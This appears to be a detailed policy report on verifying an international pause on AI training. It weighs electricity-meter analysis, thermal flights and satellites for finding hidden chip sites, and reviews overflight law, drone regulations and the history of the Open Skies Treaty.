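Splitting a run across many sites makes each one harder to recognize, but it gives searchers more chances to find one. If a search has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing each of 130 sites, it has a 93 percent chance of exposing at least one. The chances are not fully independent, since a cheater would probably hide all the sites in the same way. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a network.

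The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the Scher treaty, has changed its draft to force a cheater to use more sites. The original required registration for sites with more computing power than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new version also requires registration for sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site must hold a copy of the model in that memory, so the threshold limits the size of the model that unregistered sites can train. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles a cheater's costs and multiplies the number of sites by five. It expects a frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who would have to visit them could report the network.

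### Why the relevant size keeps falling

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings, satellites can find an undisguised site with 10,000 H100s but not one with 1,100. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes for the Scher treaty, a tenfold reduction would take nearly six years.

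But slower progress gives a cheater more time. Today, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a run started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake it. Rahman calculates that under the treaty this limit would rise to about two years. A cheater could then do the same training run with roughly a fifth as many chips, so the site could be smaller.

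Better chips also reduce the heat. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s needs about 26 kW including cooling, while newer chips could do the same work on about 18 kW with air cooling or 15 kW with liquid cooling.

### Finding small sites in electricity records

Rahman states that sites below the monitoring threshold could not be detected by thermal or electrical means. Parshall tests the electrical half of that claim and finds it too pessimistic, at least where inspectors can trust the meters.

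A 16-chip site draws about as much power as 20 American households, so it would stand out on a household meter. On its own business meter, it would still stand out because its load hardly changes between day and night. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kW, a seventh of the load of a 16-chip site, to help them find cannabis growers.

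British Columbia is the closest precedent. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that they used some 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 percent with smart meters, data analysis and field inspections. It also compared the electricity entering each local line with the amount customers on that line paid for, but it introduced this system too late to explain much of the early reduction. The comparison detects only unpaid electricity, so it would miss a data center that paid its bills.

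Chips behind a larger customer's meter are harder to find. Parshall assumes that a site can blend in if its host uses at least five times as much electricity. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips in this way. Meter data can't tell inspectors which of them to visit, so they would have to choose at random. The number of inspections needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site is

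inspections = hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1/sites)) ÷ chance that a visit succeeds

This assumes that inspectors do not return to a host they have already checked. The table spreads the inspections over two years.

| Operations in the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | If half of visits succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
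| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more hosts. A run of 10^24 operations, near the Scher treaty's limit, would need only two 16-chip sites. Parshall does not calculate that case, but the same formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000. By that standard, the search is practical for a run of 10^26 operations but not for one near the treaty's limit.

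The published counts are also somewhat optimistic because they are based on the assumption that meter data exposes every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. When Parshall tried a simple screen for a lasting 20 percent rise in monthly use, it missed 17 to 26 percent of these sites, which roughly doubles the number of random inspections needed. More sensitive methods look for the regular pulse in power that training produces, but false alarms are a problem. One a day on each of America's 200,000 local lines would add up to about six million a month.

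Parshall leaves out off-grid power. A site with its own generator would not appear in a utility's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively simple way for a facility of any size to evade power monitoring.

### Combining flights with power records

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using images and electricity records together because the two are independent, so either may reveal a data center that the other misses. That is reasonable for photographs, but thermal images and electricity records often lead to the same mistakes. For example, a refrigerated warehouse gives off steady heat because it has a steady electrical load, so both methods would flag it. If electricity records have already flagged a building, a daylight photograph may therefore add more than a thermal image, since it might show details such as loading docks for refrigerated trucks.

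Parshall reports that Malaysia's national utility already uses drones and handheld thermal devices, as well as tracking spikes in demand and signs of meter tampering. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports seizures from raids on cryptocurrency miners who stole electricity. These figures support combining the methods, but they don't show how much the flights contributed because the sites that drones helped to find aren't counted separately.

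Heat measurements are most informative when they don't match a building's metered electricity. A building that gives off a megawatt of heat but buys only 100 kW from the grid must be getting energy from somewhere else. Thermal flights could therefore cover part of the gap that Parshall leaves. A generator that is 40 percent efficient releases 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity it produces, so a site that switches from the grid to such a generator gives off about two and a half times as much heat. Solar panels avoid the exhaust but need space. Supplying 26 kW around the clock would take roughly 650 square meters of panels in a sunny place, plus batteries.

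Flights could also test whether the records have been falsified. Parshall's results apply to a country that trusts its own meters, but under an international agreement, the government suspected of cheating may control the utility. Observers could fly over randomly chosen buildings and compare their heat with the records. This might reveal a megawatt missing from the records, but estimating power from heat is too imprecise to detect a missing 26 kW.

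The combination is therefore most promising for medium-sized sites. A site with 2,048 H100s uses about 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide that load. At ten sites a day, one aircraft could photograph them all in just over three months, and analysts could look for more cooling equipment than the host's business would need. To find 16 chips, they would have to spot the equivalent of one extra air conditioner on any of 235,000 sites. Flights would add almost nothing at that scale, and the search would depend on meters, random inspections and people willing to talk.

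## Why aircraft need permission and satellites do not

A foreign government would break international law by sending an aircraft to photograph American industrial sites without American consent, but a satellite operator can photograph the same sites without asking permission.

### The rule for aircraft

The governing text is the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which now has 193 parties. In Article 1, the parties recognize that every state, including those outside the convention, has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace. Lawyers regard this rule as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed the convention. The Soviet Union joined only in 1970, but its airspace was just as closed before then.

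Article 2 extends a state's territory to its territorial waters, which can reach 22 km from the coast under the later UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Foreign ships may cross these waters without permission if their passage is harmless, but foreign aircraft need permission to fly over them.

Five other articles affect an observation flight directly.

| Article | Rule | Effect on observers |
|---|---|---|
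| 3 | Military, customs and police aircraft need authorization | A foreign air force cannot fly over without consent |
| 5 | Civil aircraft on unscheduled flights need no prior permission | A chartered plane may enter, but the state can order it to land |
| 8 | Pilotless aircraft need special authorization | A drone needs consent whoever owns it |
| 9 | A state may close areas for military necessity or public safety | The sky above a particular site can be off limits |
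| 36 | A state may prohibit or regulate cameras in aircraft | A plane with permission to enter may still not take pictures |

Article 5 seems to let a private company fly a chartered plane over another country without permission, but that country could ban cameras under Article 36, which would defeat the purpose of the flight. A 1984 amendment also lets a state order a civil aircraft to land if it reasonably suspects a purpose inconsistent with the convention's aims. Governments adopted the amendment after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The main risk to the crew of a chartered plane would therefore be arrest.

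Article 36 was written with film cameras in mind. It probably covers thermal cameras too, but it may not cover air samplers. A state could still stop an air sampler under Article 35, which lets governments restrict other items on board for reasons of public order and safety.

Under Article 9, a state must notify the other parties and the International Civil Aviation Organization of every area it closes permanently. A state trying to hide a site would therefore attract attention if it created a new prohibited zone around an apparently ordinary warehouse, but not if the site were inside a large military zone closed long before the agreement.

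A state can waive all of these rules. Article 3 allows authorization "by special agreement or otherwise", and an AI agreement could provide it, as the Treaty on Open Skies did for military observation flights. That treaty is unrelated to the commercial "open skies" agreements that the United States has with more than 130 partners. Those let airlines choose their routes and prices, but give no one a right to observe the ground.

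### How orbit became open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains nearly the opposite rule. All states are free to use outer space, and none may claim sovereignty over any part of it. A satellite above China is therefore outside Chinese jurisdiction, even if it photographs Chinese rooftops in detail.

Governments accepted satellite overflight in practice before they put it in writing. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the satellite crossed dozens of countries and none of them protested. American officials were already planning photographic satellites and welcomed the precedent. The Soviet government had been much less tolerant of aircraft. In February 1956 it protested against the GENETRIX balloons, and President Eisenhower stopped the launches.

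The Central Intelligence Agency then sent the U-2, a reconnaissance plane that flew at about 21 km, where American officials hoped Soviet defenses could not reach it. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the country. The American government at first said that a weather plane had strayed off course. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody, and Eisenhower had to admit what the flight was for. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and the overflights of the Soviet Union ended. The American government defended them as a necessary response to Soviet secrecy but did not claim a legal right to make them.

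In August 1960, an American Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union objected to such satellites, and in 1962 it proposed a United Nations declaration against collecting intelligence from space. It dropped the demand the following year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, or to obstruct that verification through deliberate concealment.

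Some developing countries still wanted a right to refuse civilian imaging of their land, but the UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing did not grant it. The principles give a photographed state only access to the data at reasonable cost. They are not binding, and they cover only remote sensing for managing natural resources, land use and the environment, so a search for hidden chips falls outside them. The legal case for such a search rests on the freedom to use space and on more than sixty years of practice. These are a secure basis for taking pictures, but they do not oblige any state to leave its data centers uncovered.

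### Where airspace ends

No treaty sets the height where national airspace ends and space begins. A common choice is 100 km, near the height where the air is so thin that a winged craft would have to travel at about orbital speed to get enough lift. The United States awards astronaut status above 80 km and has resisted a legal definition. A UN committee has discussed the question since the 1960s without settling it.

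The gap does not matter in practice because nothing useful for observation can stay inside it. The highest-flying uncrewed balloon, which Japan's space agency launched in 2013, reached about 54 km. In 2019, Japan's Tsubame satellite needed an ion engine to hold an orbit at 167 km for a week. Between those heights, the air is too thin to support a balloon or a wing and too thick for a satellite to stay up for long. Rockets can cross the gap but spend only minutes there.

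High-altitude balloons and solar drones fly far below the disputed zone. One such drone, Airbus's Zephyr, stayed up for 64 days in 2022 at around 20 km. It can remain over a region almost as persistently as a group of satellites, but it is legally a pilotless aircraft, so it needs authorization under Article 8. The convention's technical rules also require consent before an uncrewed balloon crosses another country, with an exception for light weather balloons.

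China and the United States both treated a height of about 18 km as national airspace in 2023. On January 28, a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed part of Canada and then drifted over the continental United States until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. The American government said it was a surveillance balloon and had violated American sovereignty. China said it was a civilian research airship blown off course by wind, and protested against the use of force. But China also expressed regret for the unintended entry and never argued that the balloon was high enough to need no permission. The United States objected to the balloon's presence in its airspace, so the objection still applied after the Pentagon assessed that the balloon had collected no intelligence while crossing the country.

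### Observing from outside the border

An aircraft can fly without consent over the high seas and over the waters just beyond the territorial sea, and point its camera toward the land. The distance to the horizon is

horizon distance = √(2 × Earth's radius × height)

which gives about 505 km for an aircraft at 20 km. The useful range is much shorter, because the camera looks across the landscape at a shallow angle. The table shows what happens to the view from 20 km up as the site gets farther away. It assumes a thermal lens 30 cm wide and air clear enough to pass 80 percent of visible light from directly overhead.

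| Distance to the site | Viewing angle above horizontal | Finest thermal detail | Visible light that gets through | Roof hidden behind a 3 m screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 22° | 2 m | 55% | 8 m |
| 100 km | 11° | 4 m | 31% | 16 m |
| 200 km | 5° | 8 m | 9% | 36 m |

At 100 km, the thermal image is slightly coarser than the 3.5 m resolution HotSat-1 achieved from orbit, so the aircraft no longer has the advantage that justified using it. A low wall around the cooling equipment would hide much of the equipment from view. A building's seaward wall would be easier to see than its roof, which could occasionally help if the air intakes were on that side.

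If 100 km is the limit and the aircraft stays 22 km offshore, it can examine a strip of land about 78 km deep. Along China's coast, treated as a smooth line roughly 5,000 km long, that strip covers about 4 percent of the country. It contains a larger share of the industry, but a state that wanted to hide a data center could build farther inland. Zhongwei, one of China's official data center hubs, is more than 1,000 km from the sea. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis is over 500 km from the Gulf coast, beyond the horizon of an aircraft at an altitude of 20 km.

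Observers could also fly along a land border with the neighboring state's consent. This would let them search some inland regions, but only where the neighbor was willing to annoy the observed country.

Flights over international waters can cause a crisis too. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 km from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the crew of 24 for 11 days. The United States said the flight was lawful because it was outside territorial airspace. China argued that surveillance so close to its coast abused the freedom of overflight, and the two governments still disagree.

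A covert flight inside the border would be plainly unlawful, and an aircraft that came down would be evidence of the breach. Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011 and complained to the United Nations. If a party to an AI agreement used such a flight to investigate suspected cheating, it would risk committing the first provable violation itself. It would also have trouble using its pictures, since publishing them would mean admitting how it got them. The accused government could then talk about the intrusion instead of the data center, much as Khrushchev focused on the U-2 flight in 1960.

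### The states most able to refuse

Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the power to deny overflight weakens aerial surveillance specifically against the actors most likely to run a large hidden facility. A company hiding chips from its own government cannot close the airspace above them, so the government can send aircraft. But concealing 100,000 chips would require power, construction crews and secrecy on a scale that few actors other than a state could arrange, and a state controls its own airspace. Aerial surveillance is therefore easiest to use where hidden sites are likely to be small, and it is worst at finding small sites.

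Because satellites can still find large undisguised sites, a refusal mainly protects disguised sites and those of around a megawatt.

A refusal could be evidence of a hidden site, but its strength depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose observers think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site, and that a state with one would turn away a flight 90 percent of the time. If honest states also refuse 80 percent of the time, to protect military secrets or because they dislike being watched, a refusal raises the probability only to 22 percent. If honest states refuse 10 percent of the time, it raises the probability to 69 percent.

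Today a refusal reveals almost nothing, since any government would turn away a foreign reconnaissance plane. It would reveal more if the state had agreed in advance to admit flights, because turning one away would then break a promise, which honest states would have a reason to avoid. This does not fully answer Koopmanschap and Barten's objection, because a state that already planned to cheat could decline to promise, or could promise and then delay flights by citing weather, safety or secret sites.

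### American rules for flights near data centers

An aircraft with permission to enter a country must still follow that country's flight rules. Under Article 11 of the Chicago Convention, those rules apply equally to foreign and domestic aircraft.

American law is fairly permissive about crewed airplanes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the EPA needed no warrant to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from public airspace. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that federal agents needed one to aim a thermal camera at a private home to look for heat from cannabis lamps. A large data center is more like the chemical plant, but a 16-chip site could be in somebody's house. Both rulings concern American officials, so it is unclear how they would apply to foreign inspectors the government had invited. Federal law also makes it a crime to photograph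 military installations that the president has designated for protection, unless their commanders allow it.

Drones face tighter limits, since an ordinary commercial operator must generally stay below 400 feet (about 120 m) and keep the drone in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been preparing a rule for longer flights, Part 108, but it was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until it takes effect, a drone survey of hundreds of sites would need either special approval or a pilot near each one.

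A private company currently needs a government sponsor to request drone restrictions around its site, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. A rule that the FAA (2026) proposed in May would let owners of critical infrastructure apply directly. The published notice set a July 6 deadline for comments, but *9,000 New Drone Restrictions?* (Dockrell 2026) gave the date as August 5. The FAA had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

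Some data centers would qualify. The FAA lists those whose loss could seriously harm national security or the continuity of government, and those that support services several sectors depend on. It also lists internet exchange points and associated data centers with peak traffic of at least one terabit per second. A site that only trains AI models might have trouble meeting these tests, since a pause in training would not immediately disrupt a hospital or a bank. One that runs models for thousands of businesses would have a stronger case. The FAA's cost estimate uses a scenario in which more than 9,000 facilities of all kinds obtain restrictions.

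The standard restriction would still allow considerable observation from the air. It would generally extend from the ground to 400 feet and stay within the owner's property lines, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). Qualified drone operators could still cross the restricted area if they broadcast their identity, notified the facility and crossed in the shortest practicable time, but they could not circle to watch a chiller. The rule would not affect crewed airplanes, such as the one that photographed Colossus, or drones flown just outside the property lines, as Floodlight's was at Southaven.

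A second, stricter kind of restriction would protect military and security agency sites, and other fixed sites that those agencies endorse. Anyone else would need both the responsible agency's permission and the FAA's approval to fly there, and a violation could be a federal crime. The government would probably use this option to protect any secret AI cluster it operated. The FAA would normally publish each proposed restriction for public comment, which would reveal the site's location, but it could skip that step for good cause.

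State laws add further limits, and whether they cover a data center depends on how each one defines critical infrastructure:

- **Florida:** Lawmakers raised the penalty for knowingly flying a drone over a critical infrastructure facility from a misdemeanor to a felony, with an exception for some commercial flights, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1121* (2025).
- **New York:** Since August 25, 2026, the prohibited space has extended 500 feet beyond a facility's boundary and 400 feet above it. The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority* (2026) lists exemptions for journalism, commerce and other lawful purposes.
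- **Missouri:** A law signed in June 2026 bans drone flights over designated sites such as power plants and waterworks, as StateScoop's *Missouri expands drone restrictions around critical infrastructure as World Cup starts* (2026) reports.

New York's exemptions might cover an observer who followed federal rules. If they did not, the state's 500-foot margin would rule out a flight from directly across the road.

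### Chinese rules

China's State Council and Central Military Commission jointly issued a national drone regulation that took effect on January 1, 2024, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Regulations for UAV Management* (2023). The regulation bars foreign and foreign-controlled drones from surveying and mapping in China. It also prohibits unauthorized filming of military and other secret sites. Foreign observers would therefore need an exemption from the rules on what they may record, as well as permission to fly.

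Local rules vary widely. In Shanghai, drone operators may fly below 120 m in the green zones of an official map, but all airspace above that height is restricted, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026). The city had about 220,000 registered drones at the end of 2025 and more than 3.2 million flights a year, so a small drone near an industrial park would not look unusual.

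Beijing has gone much further. In August 2025 it made its entire administrative region restricted airspace, where every drone flight needs approval from the air traffic authority, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). Rules that took effect on May 1, 2026 also ban the sale and rental of drones in the city. Only the owner of a drone that was already registered and verified may bring it into the city, Unmanned Airspace reports. According to Newsday (2026), there are exceptions for universities, research institutions and public safety, but these users still need permission.

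A revised national Civil Aviation Law also took effect on July 1, 2026, tightening oversight of the companies that make, import and operate civil drones, according to Xinhua's *China adopts revised Civil Aviation Law* (2025). Neither the Beijing nor the Shanghai rules single out data centers, but Beijing's ban covers every building in the city. A reporter who wanted to repeat Floodlight's flight in Beijing would have to ask the authorities first, even if a neighbor offered a backyard to fly from.

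## Reciprocal overflight by treaty: Open Skies

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, each party may make up to a fixed number of observation flights over the others each year and must accept flights over its own territory in return. The observing state doesn't have to allege a violation or give any other reason for a flight.

The Open Skies Treaty can't be used to look for data centers in the two countries where a search would matter most, because the United States has left it and China never joined. But its text is a detailed example of a right to reciprocal overflight, and its history shows how such a right can fail.

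### From Eisenhower's proposal to the treaty

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other from the air. *20 years of Open Skies*, from the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the treaty's commission, quotes him as wanting to guard "against the possibility of a great surprise attack". The offer was reciprocal, but the United States would have learned more from it because the Soviet Union was much more secretive. Khrushchev rejected it, and the Americans turned to balloons, the U-2 and satellites.

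President George H. W. Bush revived the idea on May 12, 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the next year. Before those talks ended, Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement in 1991, which allowed four flights a year over each country.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged during the talks that the negotiators were designing the flights largely for their symbolic effect. It distinguished confidence building, where states open themselves to general scrutiny, from aerial monitoring, where observers look for specific objects that an agreement limits. A search for hidden chips would be monitoring, so some of the treaty's terms are poorly suited to it.

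Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, but it did not enter into force until January 1, 2002. Every signatory with a quota of eight or more flights had to ratify it first, which let Russia delay it for years.

### Quotas and distances

A party's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept each year, and its active quota is the number it may make. The active quota can't exceed the passive one. According to the OSCE, quotas depend on a country's area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance. The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party for quotas. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine had 12 each, and Portugal had two.

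No party may use more than half of its active quota on any single party. The United States could therefore make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus, although its allies could use the other 21.

The treaty also limits the length of each flight according to the airfield where it starts. The maximum is 5,000 km from Kubinka, near Moscow, and 6,500 km from Magadan in the Russian Far East. It is 4,900 km from Washington Dulles, 1,200 km in Germany and 250 km in the Faroe Islands. The annexes, which NTI reproduces, prevent a government from putting parts of its territory out of range by offering only remote airfields. No point on its mainland may be farther from the nearest such airfield than 35 percent of the maximum flight distance, so an aircraft can fly to any point there and back with 30 percent of its allowance to spare.

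### One mission, step by step

The procedure below follows the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002).

1. **Notice.** The observing state announces its arrival at least 72 hours ahead. It names the aircraft, the crew, the airfield and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. The host replies within 24 hours and may insist on supplying the aircraft itself.
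2. **Arrival.** The host checks that covers still block every sensor opening. Nobody can remove these covers from inside the aircraft, so the crew can't take pictures on the way in.
3. **Inspection.** If the visitors bring the aircraft, the host's experts may examine it and its sensors. If the host supplies it, the visitors may examine the sensors. Either inspection must normally end at least four hours before takeoff.
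4. **Mission plan.** The visitors now disclose the route. The host has four hours to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides haven't agreed after eight hours, the visitors may cancel without losing a flight from their quota.
5. **Flight.** Takeoff comes at least 24 hours after the visitors submit the plan, and the flight must end within 96 hours of their arrival. On a visiting aircraft, the host may place two flight monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor at each sensor station. The crew must fly straight between the points in the plan and may not circle over a site or transmit any data.
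6. **Data.** The two sides seal the film or tape together. Each gets an original or a first-generation copy, and every other party may request copies too. A report of the mission goes to all parties within seven days of the visitors' departure.

A host can propose a new route only if weather makes the flight unsafe, an airfield is unusable, or the plan breaks the treaty's rules, so military secrecy is not a valid reason. The route may cross airspace that the host has closed as hazardous. In that case the host must explain the hazard, then suspend it or suggest another altitude, route or time, and its changes may not put any point in the country out of view. This right of access is much stronger than under ordinary airspace law, which lets a state close an area.

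The host still learns of a flight at least four days before takeoff and of its route at least one day before. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that this notice gives the host time to suspend sensitive military activities.

### What the permitted sensors would show of a data center

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. The right-hand column applies those limits to the equipment that reveals a data center.

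| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it could show at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Cooling towers, rows of chillers, generators and transformers |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 cm | Which individual outlets are warm |
| Side-looking radar | 3 m | Buildings and the largest equipment, through cloud |

Spitzer (2018) explains in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the negotiators chose these limits so that observers could recognize a tank without learning the details of its antenna. The 30 cm limit on photographs removes most of the advantage of flying low, because an aircraft has to stay high enough that its pictures are only about as sharp as the best commercial satellite images. The radar limit is coarser than what radar satellites now achieve. Lidar and air samplers are not on the list of permitted sensors,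 although the parties can add new categories by consensus.

The treaty would allow infrared images at a resolution that satellites can't match. In an image with 50 cm cells, the one-meter exhaust vent from the earlier example always fills at least one whole cell. Apart from optical blur, it would therefore show its full 20°C difference from the roof, compared with about 1.6°C at HotSat-1's resolution. One of the 5.5-meter fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha would span 11 cells. The permitted resolution is therefore good enough to distinguish a data center's cooling plant from its surroundings, even at a site of about a megawatt, but observers could not tell from the images whether the plant cooled chips or a hospital.

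The limit also restricts sharpness but not the area one flight can cover. By the diffraction formula, a 5 cm thermal lens reaches 50 cm resolution from about 2 km up, and a 25 cm lens from about 10 km. From that height, the larger lens could cover a wider strip at the same resolution if the detector had enough pixels.

The flights would still cover little of Russia each year. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted a strip 5 km wide for an infrared sensor. At that width, if all 42 flights over Russia and Belarus used their full distance of 5,000 to 6,500 km, they would cover 1.05 to 1.4 million square kilometers a year, equal to 6 to 8 percent of Russia's area. One complete pass would take more than 12 years. Still-photo cameras may cover far more, up to 50 km on each side, but even from an altitude of 10 km they would view the edge of that strip at only 11 degrees below the horizontal.

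The rules on routes and timing hinder a thermal search more than the resolution limit does. Night flights would best reveal a data center's steady heat, but Spitzer reports that observers had flown only by day. The ban on circling prevents an aircraft from waiting overhead until an operator has to restart its machines, and the day's warning gives the operator time to switch them off. Even if one party sent all 21 of its permitted flights over the same Russian site, and the operator stopped work for a full day each time, the operator would lose less than 6 percent of its computing for the year.

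A data center's chillers would still appear in an ordinary photograph after its chips were stopped. Spitzer describes the treaty as suited to static inventory and infrastructure, such as airfields and missile sites, rather than short-term activity. A large data center is also static infrastructure, so the treaty's terms would work reasonably well for checking that one exists, though a satellite would too.

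### Why the infrared sensors stayed off the aircraft

The infrared limit had almost no practical effect while Russia and the United States were parties. The treaty barred infrared scanners until the end of 2005 unless both sides of a flight agreed to use one. It also left the commission to decide how to test them, including the smallest temperature difference that a test should count. *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, reports that the parties had still not introduced infrared or radar by June 2020, 18 years after the treaty took effect.

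The certification rules help explain the delay. Before an aircraft can carry a new sensor, its owner must invite all the other parties to examine it on the ground and in the air. If those that attend can't agree on the report, the aircraft stays out of service until they do, so one government can hold up a sensor. The United States delayed Russia's digital cameras in this way in 2013 and again in September 2018. A US defense law of August 2018 also withheld money for approving infrared or radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty.

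Germany came closest to using infrared. Its new Airbus A319 was the first Open Skies aircraft to carry an infrared sensor and was making certification flights in autumn 2021, according to Janes' *Germany certifies A319 OH Open Skies aircraft*. Spitzer says the planned resolution was 85 cm from about 1,500 m up. In cells of that size, the one-meter vent would look between 7 and 20°C warmer than the roof, depending on how it lined up with them, so this camera too could have detected a chiller's outlets. But by the time of the certification flights, the United States had left the treaty and Russia was about to. It isn't publicly clear whether Germany has since used the sensor on a treaty flight.

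The treaty therefore offers no test of whether thermal flights can find or check a data center. It does show that permission in principle to use a sensor can be of little use if rival states must approve every new instrument.

### The flights and the disputes

By June 2020, the parties had flown more than 1,500 observation flights, about 500 of them over Russia and Belarus. SWP concludes that the flights generally went ahead without major problems. In 2017, a fairly typical recent year, there were about 100. Russia used its full quota of 42 flights, seven over the United States and the rest over other NATO countries. The United States flew 16 times over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over each other, so nearly all the flights crossed the old East–West divide.

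Between March and July 2014, during the crisis that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea, Western states made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine. *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures*, from the British defense institute RUSI, credits such missions with giving a more complete understanding of Russia's incursion. The flights did not stop the war, and unarmed aircraft could not enter the combat zone.

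Two disputes damaged the treaty most. One concerned Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave of about 15,000 square kilometers between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014, a Polish crew flew back and forth over it for several hours, and Russia had to close the local airspace to other traffic. The flight stayed within the 5,000 km that the treaty allows from Kubinka, but Russia then limited flights over the exclave to 500 km. SWP considers this a breach of the rules but not a serious loss, because observers could still see enough of the territory.

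That judgment holds for cameras with a wide view. But a thermal search that covers a strip 5 km wide would need 3,000 km of flying to cover Kaliningrad once, so a single flight under the Russian limit would cover only a sixth of the region.

The other dispute was over Georgia. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of the border of a state that is not a party. Russia recognized the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent in 2008 and, according to the Swedish institute SIPRI, used this rule from 2010 to forbid flights near them. Georgia and the other parties regarded both regions as Georgian, so in their view the rule did not apply. The restriction mattered little in practice because cameras can see farther than 10 km to the side. But Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012, and in late 2017 the dispute blocked agreement on the 2018 flight quotas.

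Under the treaty, if the parties can't agree on a state's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's numbers remain. Even so, there were no observation flights in 2018 apart from one special mission in December, after a naval clash between Russia and Ukraine in the Kerch Strait.

Other refusals were smaller. Turkey turned away a Russian flight near the Syrian border in 2016. In September 2019, Russia rejected part of an American and Canadian route over central Siberia, where it was holding a large military exercise. The United States answered the Kaliningrad limit by restricting Russian flights over Alaska and the Pacific islands. Several of these governments gave technical or legal reasons. The permitted grounds were narrow, but no outside authority could decide whether a government had stayed within them, because the commission works by consensus and the accused state has a vote.

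### The withdrawals and what remains

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on May 22, 2020, citing Kaliningrad and the Georgian border, and left in November after the required six months, losing its right to the shared images. Russia then demanded that America's allies stop passing images to Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*. Russia did not get assurances it considered sufficient. It gave notice in June 2021 and, according to SIPRI, left on December 18.

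OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 parties. Belarus is still among them, although Moscow had announced that Belarus, like Russia, would leave the treaty. In October 2025, a Belarusian official told the treaty's review conference that the country intended to stay, according to BelTA's *MFA* (2025).

There appears to be no public count of flights for 2026, but the membership suggests that little is left to observe. Of the 32 parties, 28 now belong to NATO. If these still refrain from flying over each other, they can observe only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and Ukraine is at war. The remaining members can keep their crews trained and the procedures in use, but the treaty no longer covers the United States or Russia, the countries it was mainly written for.

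China could apply to join. The treaty is open to any state that the commission judges able and willing to contribute, but every party must consent. Cyprus has been waiting since 2002 because Turkey objects, and a Greek–Turkish dispute over whether to put its application on the agenda kept the commission from making any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012.

### Whether satellites made the flights redundant

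The Trump administration argued that the United States could get better pictures from satellites and that Russia was exploiting the flights for espionage. Its case on picture quality was strong, since American reconnaissance satellites aren't limited to 30 cm resolution. They also operate without four days' notice or Russian monitors on board. RUSI saw "some merit" in the view that the treaty had outlived its usefulness.

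The espionage charge is weaker. American experts helped certify Russia's sensors and checked them before each flight, and American escorts were on board throughout. From 2002 to 2020, the United States made about three times as many flights over Russia as Russia made over the United States. A photograph of a power station or a command post can still be useful to an enemy even if everybody followed the rules. Any country that allows the flights accepts that risk, and Washington had decided that the benefits no longer justified it.

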